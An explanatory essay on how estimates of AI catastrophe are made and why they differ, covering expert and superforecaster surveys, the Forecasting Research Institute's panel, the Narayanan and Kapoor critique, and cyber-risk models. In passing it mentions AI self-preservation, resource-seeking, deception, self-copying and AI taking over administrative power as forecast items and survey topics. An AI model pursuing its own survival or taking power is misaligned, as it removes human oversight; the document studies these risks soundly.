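Recruitment can also favor people with particular views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey that recruited most of its participants through posts on X and an AI newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers, to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to give high estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

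### What specialists know

Severin Field wanted to find out why experts disagree about existential risk, and suspected that many had never encountered the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they are probably based on seven people.

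Field asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would still tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. Field's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. For "scalable oversight", methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Nobody was that unfamiliar with "machine learning algorithms".

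The opinions formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. The second group expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and knew the safety terms better. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

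*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found a similar division in a very different source, interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Disagreement about extinction came mainly from different views on whether people can design a complex system to behave as intended or whether behaviour emerges that nobody designed, and moral values had little to do with it.

Field concluded that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments. The data only partly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since a researcher who worries about AI has more reason to read the literature and pick up its vocabulary than one who finds the premise silly. People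 who know what a rising sign is probably take astrology more seriously than people who don't, and people who know what radiative forcing is probably take climate change more seriously. Astrology is false and climate change is real, so a correlation between familiarity and belief doesn't show whether the belief is true.

Field's experiment is better evidence, because everyone read something new. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, among them the AI researcher Stuart Russell's account of the problem and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been chance, and the different passages had much the same effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether ignorance causes scepticism. The adversarial collaboration was a stronger test, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on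 the subject and learned to summarise their opponents' arguments well. They ended with an estimate of 0.12%.

Many people in Field's survey were less sceptical than the two clusters suggest. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including most academics and industry researchers, although 43% thought such risks were overstated. Someone could hold both views if they put the risk at 1% and thought public discussion implied 20%. Field acknowledged that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

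### The expert panel

The institute's newer project avoids some of these problems by surveying a broader group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the surveys, which go to computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about major risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the unconditional medians.

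| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Experts therefore disagree about the risk partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

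The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, more than twice the panel's 5%. The panel's estimate is lower even though AI has become far more capable since then. Opinion may have shifted, but the panel also includes economists and other specialists who didn't choose to study AI's dangers, and the exact wording of the question differed. Without the same people answering both times, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

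Superforecasters were sometimes more worried than experts. The panel also estimated the chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed on that subject in the panel's fourth round, and that experts expected more progress where they differed.

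The institute also confused a share with a probability when it first reported some of the panel's answers. In an early question, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would judge, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported these percentages as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone who answers 20% for rapid progress might think there is a one-in-five chance that everybody will agree it was rapid, or might be sure that a fifth of the panel will say so whatever happens. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

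In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts by four AI models. Their median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, against the experts' 5%. For 2050, the models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, which implies a mean of 5.25%. Using the mean instead of the median would make little difference here, but using different models might. OpenAI and Anthropic had made two each, and all four were presumably exposed to the published forecasts of human experts, so they may share errors, like the nine models that rated British jobs.

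### Bias or knowledge

The gap between AI experts and superforecasters grows with the severity of the event.

| Study | Event | Experts or concerned group | Superforecasters or sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills 10% of people by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
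| Collaboration, 2023 | AI kills 60% of people by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

The ratios from the collaboration are larger partly because the team recruited people who disagreed. But in both the tournament and the collaboration, the ratio is higher for the worse event. Superforecasters accept that AI will do serious damage but doubt that the damage will spread to most of humanity.

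One explanation is that the experts are biased towards their own subject. People who expect disaster are more likely to become experts on it, and they then work with colleagues who agree. The two camps in the collaboration each thought that a change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative events of the next few years, so their views depend partly on what their peers think. A reader commenting on the institute's summary suggested that AI safety researchers also have a motive to believe in the risk. If they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The reader also thought that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

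The other explanation is that the experts know something the superforecasters don't. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within two years. In one large comparison, the average question was open for 214 days. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, and nothing like the arrival of machines more capable than people has happened before. Another commenter argued that this is why the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to give reasons for it, while a sceptic can point to history. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over a recent 18-month period by more than AI experts did.

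Both explanations are probably true, but of different parts of the question. AI researchers know more than superforecasters about how fast systems are improving and how hard they are to control, which are the subjects of Carlsmith's first and third premises. They have no special knowledge of how governments would react to a disaster, or how hard it would be to kill people in remote places. Those factors determine whether a disaster leads to extinction, and the table shows the widest disagreement there. Superforecasters study wars and governments for their forecasts, so they may well judge these factors better, although nobody has tested either group on a disaster of that size.

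### Compared with the job labellers

Coelli and Borland suspected the researchers who labelled jobs in 2013 of the same bias towards their own subject. But Walsh's specialists marked fewer occupations as at risk than either the non-experts or the 2013 group did. Walsh had written to authors from whole conferences, while the 2013 group came together around a workshop on automation. Estimates of AI catastrophe were also higher from a small group assembled because of its interest in the subject. AI Impacts, which invited authors from whole conferences as Walsh did, got a lower median than the 2021 survey of specialists in long-term AI risk, although the specialists were asked a broader question.

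Like the 2013 group, Rosenberg and colleagues chose clear cases. They looked for people whose estimates were below 1% or above 10%, which left out most of those who would have given AI Impacts' median answer. That was a sensible way to study a disagreement, but the gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore describes the two ends of expert opinion and is little guide to how many people hold each view.

The tournament's organisers published the individual forecasts, so readers can combine them using a method other than the median. Nobody can do this with the votes of Frey and Osborne's group, because Frey and Osborne published only the final labels.

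## What the automation case does and does not show about AI catastrophe

The history of the 47% suggests an argument about estimates of AI catastrophe:

1. Estimates of automation risk changed severalfold with the way researchers designed their studies.
2. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe depend on similar choices.
3. A single estimate of AI catastrophe therefore tells readers little unless they know how somebody arrived at it.

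The evidence for the first premise is strong. Lorenz and colleagues got results from 12% to 57% with the same Austrian experts and the same survey. The gap between 47% and 9% isn't enough to establish the premise by itself, because Arntz and colleagues changed several things at once. Some of the variation is not error, since some of the studies counted different things. The automation studies are a reason to ask what a figure measures, but they don't show that every figure is arbitrary.

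The second premise holds for most of the choices:

| Choice | Automation | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | 29 of 70 occupations at risk (robotics experts) or 37 (non-experts) | 0.38% (superforecasters) or 3% (AI experts) for extinction by 2100 |
| What counts | 47% of German employees (whole occupations) or 15% (tasks) | 2.13% for the death of a tenth of humanity or 0.38% for extinction (superforecasters) |
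| How researchers combine the judgements | 12% or 45% of Austrian jobs | 2.2% (median) or 12% (mean) for the same 22 people |
| Where the cutoff lies | 64% of US employees (50% cutoff) or 31% (90% cutoff) | 58% of AI researchers gave at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10% |

The parallel with automation is weakest for the cutoff, because a probability of extinction involves no threshold unless somebody counts how many researchers gave at least 10%. The public's estimates of extinction risk also differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on whether people answered in percentages or in the form "1 in X", and automation research has no known counterpart to that gap.

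The automation case shows only that readers should find out what event a figure refers to, by what date, and what method produced it before they use it, and it doesn't show which figure is right.

### When the people disagree

The teams that produced the American automation estimates used the same 70 labels, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe come from separate judgements. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question, yet the two groups' medians differed eightfold. Knowing the tournament's full design wouldn't close that gap, because the groups hold different beliefs about AI.

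Agreement between people who reached their views independently is better evidence than agreement between studies that share labels, because those studies may share a mistake. But forecasters of AI catastrophe are only partly independent. The tournament's background material quoted earlier forecasts, and its own medians are now public. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that later forecasters may start from those medians, especially if the rules reward them for predicting each other's answers. Estimates could then converge without any new evidence.

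Learning that an estimate is unstable can be a reason to raise it as well as to lower it. Suppose someone who trusted a 3% estimate learns that other reasonable methods would have given 0.03% or 30%, and thinks the three are equally likely to be right. Their probability should rise to 11%, the average. Someone who had trusted the 30% estimate should come down to the same 11%. People who start with a small number will often need to raise it.

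### Rankings and conditions

Design choices can change the size of risk estimates without changing how the risks rank. When the model in the Austrian study changed, the share at high risk nearly quadrupled, but occupations stayed in the same order. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect something similar for AI risk in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Two models might disagree widely about how much damage AI will cause each year and still agree that one precaution would do more good than another. That agreement may be all a government needs to choose between precautions.

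Rankings aren't always stable, however. New technology partly reversed the ranking of occupations within about ten years. Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report both arrived at about 2% but doubted different steps, so they would presumably rank research projects differently. Models can also give similar results because they share a simplification. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independent inputs, which is rarely justified.

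Conditional estimates remove disagreement about how fast AI will progress, but they may leave most other disagreements in place. In the three-premise argument, Nate Soares's total was about 17 times Carlsmith's. If both assume that the advanced systems in the first premise get built, Carlsmith's figure becomes 7% (0.35 × 0.20) and Soares's becomes 90% (0.95 × 0.95), which is still 13 times as high.

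### Are the probabilities any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case against using these probabilities in policy, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, must be able to justify doing so, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster could try to justify one.

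One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Choosing this set of cases, called a reference class, always involves some judgement. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and industrial accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal makes the same point about extrapolation in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

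Another way to estimate the risk of an event nobody has observed is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress and the behaviour of governments.

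The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's record. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts have no record of predicting artificial general intelligence, however well they know current systems. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record on other subjects wouldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million disaster. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score under the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

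Those numbers are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, so luck swamps the difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, as tournament participants do, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. Let ε be the 1% floor, and suppose, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that true probabilities are spread evenly. On each rare event, the better forecaster then gains ε/4 on average under the logarithmic rule, with a variance of about ε/4. The number of rare events needed for a 95% chance of being ahead is roughly

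*n* = 1.645² × (ε/4) ÷ (ε/4)² ≈ 10.8 ÷ ε ≈ 1,080

The Brier score gives about 810, so around a thousand questions about rare events would be enough to detect such a habit, or around a hundred thousand questions of all kinds. This weakens the claim that nobody could detect it, but it doesn't help much with AI catastrophe. No forecaster has a record on close to a thousand rare disasters, and a record on earthquakes or wars might not carry over to AI.

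Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates are probably too high. They cite the self-selection of AI researchers, and suspect that people who worry about extinction are also more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic rule raises estimates too, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. In a footnote, they acknowledge reasons why estimates might be too low, but they leave these out because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. Placing the burden there may be a defensible principle of government, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

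#### The replies

Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory behind subjective probabilities. The accusation mostly does not apply, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events but say that these particular forecasts are unreliable.

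Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy, partly because they create accountability by letting anyone track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worthwhile if the outcome is clear enough to score. As an example of an unclear outcome, they cite a Metaculus question about machines matching human intelligence by 2040. Forecasters gave it 96%, but the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

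A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it, as they wrote. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader thought these should also be good policies if the risk were high.

A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to name a probability, because its spending implies one. Suppose it values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a programme would cut the risk by a tenth. If the programme costs $100 million, it is worth the money if the risk is above 0.001%. The tournament's superforecasters, its AI experts and the researchers in AI Impacts' survey all gave medians far above that, so the government can fund the programme without deciding between them. If the programme costs $1 trillion, it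 is worth the money only if the risk is above 10%, so the decision depends on which estimate the government uses. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies.

The example also assumes that we know how much the programme would reduce the risk. Another reader pointed out that this is hard to estimate. Climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so we can't easily say what a future without any safety work would look like.

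#### Their later position

Narayanan and Kapoor developed a broader view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They counted even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, and they rejected the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now emphasise AI's potential more and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They want society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks. They also plan to test whether AI can automate AI research, as many forecasts of explosive progress assume. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote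 in the first tests, which the researchers intend to repeat with newer models.

This research fits the advice they gave in 2024. The claim that AI agents can do publishable research can be tested every few months, whereas a probability of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful. The tests could show whether one supposed cause of catastrophe is getting closer, though they won't produce a probability of catastrophe.

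### The tournament's early questions

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 of these questions, out of 172 in the tournament, after their outcomes became known by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and three tests of language models. The tests were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

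| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but that may be because they expected more of technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

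Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that anyone who trusted the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that forecasting specialists beat subject experts. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

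The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including extinction. So tracking who is right about AI progress, as Hickman suggested, hasn't yet helped to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. But the test was small, with 38 questions on several subjects and only a few about AI.

Underestimating AI progress may still matter for some people's estimates of catastrophe. The experts on the institute's later panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Anyone who reasons like them and finds that progress was faster than expected should raise their estimate, unless they also learn something reassuring about safety. The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that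 artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Finding the questions worth asking

If most early questions tell us little about long-term risk, researchers can look for better ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried a procedure with four steps:

1. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.
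2. They asked which events, each with at least a 10% chance of happening, would change that probability most.
3. They turned the answers into 75 questions that somebody could settle objectively.
4. They asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

The last step gives each question a "value of information", which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. If the current estimate is 1%, an event with a 10% chance of happening might raise it to 5%, while the event not happening would lower it to about 0.56%. The average change is 0.8 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 50%, but it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, so the average change is about 0.1 points. The less dramatic event is therefore the better one to watch.

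McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

The scores are percentages of the highest possible value. The best score, 6.3%, went to a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. A question about whether AI systems would take over administrative power by 2030 scored 3.6%. That would include, for example, AI systems keeping 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. Metaculus's question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. The new questions were much better than the popular ones, but the forecasters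 expected even the best one to leave most of their uncertainty in place.

The scores also depend on how people expect to change their minds, and those expectations may be wrong. All eight forecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and the experts preferred different questions, particularly ones about whether developers had managed to align AI with human wishes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

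### Models of smaller harms

Some researchers have started with harms that already happen. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that modelling each step towards a harm can show where AI would help an attacker most. Because precedents are lacking, the numbers still have to come largely from experts, as they do in some assessments of nuclear power stations.

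Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each for one kind of cyberattack. The basic formula is

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers estimated each input to nine models of cyberattack risk without AI, using reports of past attacks and advice from experts. They then asked how the input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Because human experts are scarce and slow, a language model playing five experts answered for all nine risk models. In seven of them, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage.

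The ransomware model resembles the automation dispute on a small scale, because human and simulated experts supplied different inputs to the same formula. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of numbers and costs were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies its inputs, so these differences compounded, and the human experts' answers sometimes gave more than ten times the increase in risk that the simulated experts' answers gave.

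In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI seemed to reduce the damage, but this was partly a statistical artefact. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. However, its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the rare, very expensive attacks that raise the average. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could find out which inputs they disagree about.

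Cyberattacks at least leave records, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposes limits on AI misuse based on expected harm, uses public data on incidents to calibrate its cyberattack model. The records are incomplete, because attackers don't publish their failures and firms often hide breaches. Jackson and colleagues compare the field with flood insurance, where modellers can check their predictions against past floods. Nobody can check predictions of an AI catastrophe this way, and waiting for one to happen would defeat the purpose of the models.

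Adding up models of smaller harms won't produce an estimate of extinction risk. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a few of very many scenarios. Such a bound is useful for choosing precautions, but it can't show that a system is safe.

### What a published estimate should include

The disputes over automation and catastrophe would have been easier to follow if every estimate had stated the event, the date, any condition, the respondents, the answer scale, the rule for combining answers, and the result under the main alternatives. Publishing the exact question also helps. Because readers could see how the Forecasting Research Institute's question worked, they could point out that it had reported shares of its panel as probabilities.

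A recent survey comes close to meeting this standard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do. The experts answered in three rounds, in which they could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Among the five most severe risks, "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, had the highest probability of catastrophic harm, at 21.5%.

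| Item | The 21.5% estimate |
|---|---|
| Event | Catastrophic harm from AI's dangerous capabilities, for example over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy |
| Date | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Condition | Governments and organisations take no new precautions specific to AI |
| Respondents | 272 international AI experts |
| Scale | Probabilities spread over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic |
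| Combining rule | Mean, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Main alternatives | Still above 10% with practical precautions |

The table shows why the 21.5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 shouldn't be compared directly with the expert panel's 0.3%, which is about 70 times lower. The 21.5% estimate counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, while the panel's question concerned the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in the experts' average answer, not the possibility that they are all wrong in the same direction.

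Saeri and colleagues' main finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Like the 47% figure, this is a count above a threshold. They call 10% a reference level and warn that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it. The threshold matters even more in the scenario with precautions, where five risks were above 10% but all 24 were above 5%.

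The scale has two problems. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, losses of up to $10 billion count as severe and losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a loss of $50 billion has no obvious category. The experts also gave one set of probabilities for deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions together, and may have had different harms in mind. Anyone can use the public data to recalculate the 21.5% as a median, but finding out how much of it concerns mass death would take a new survey.
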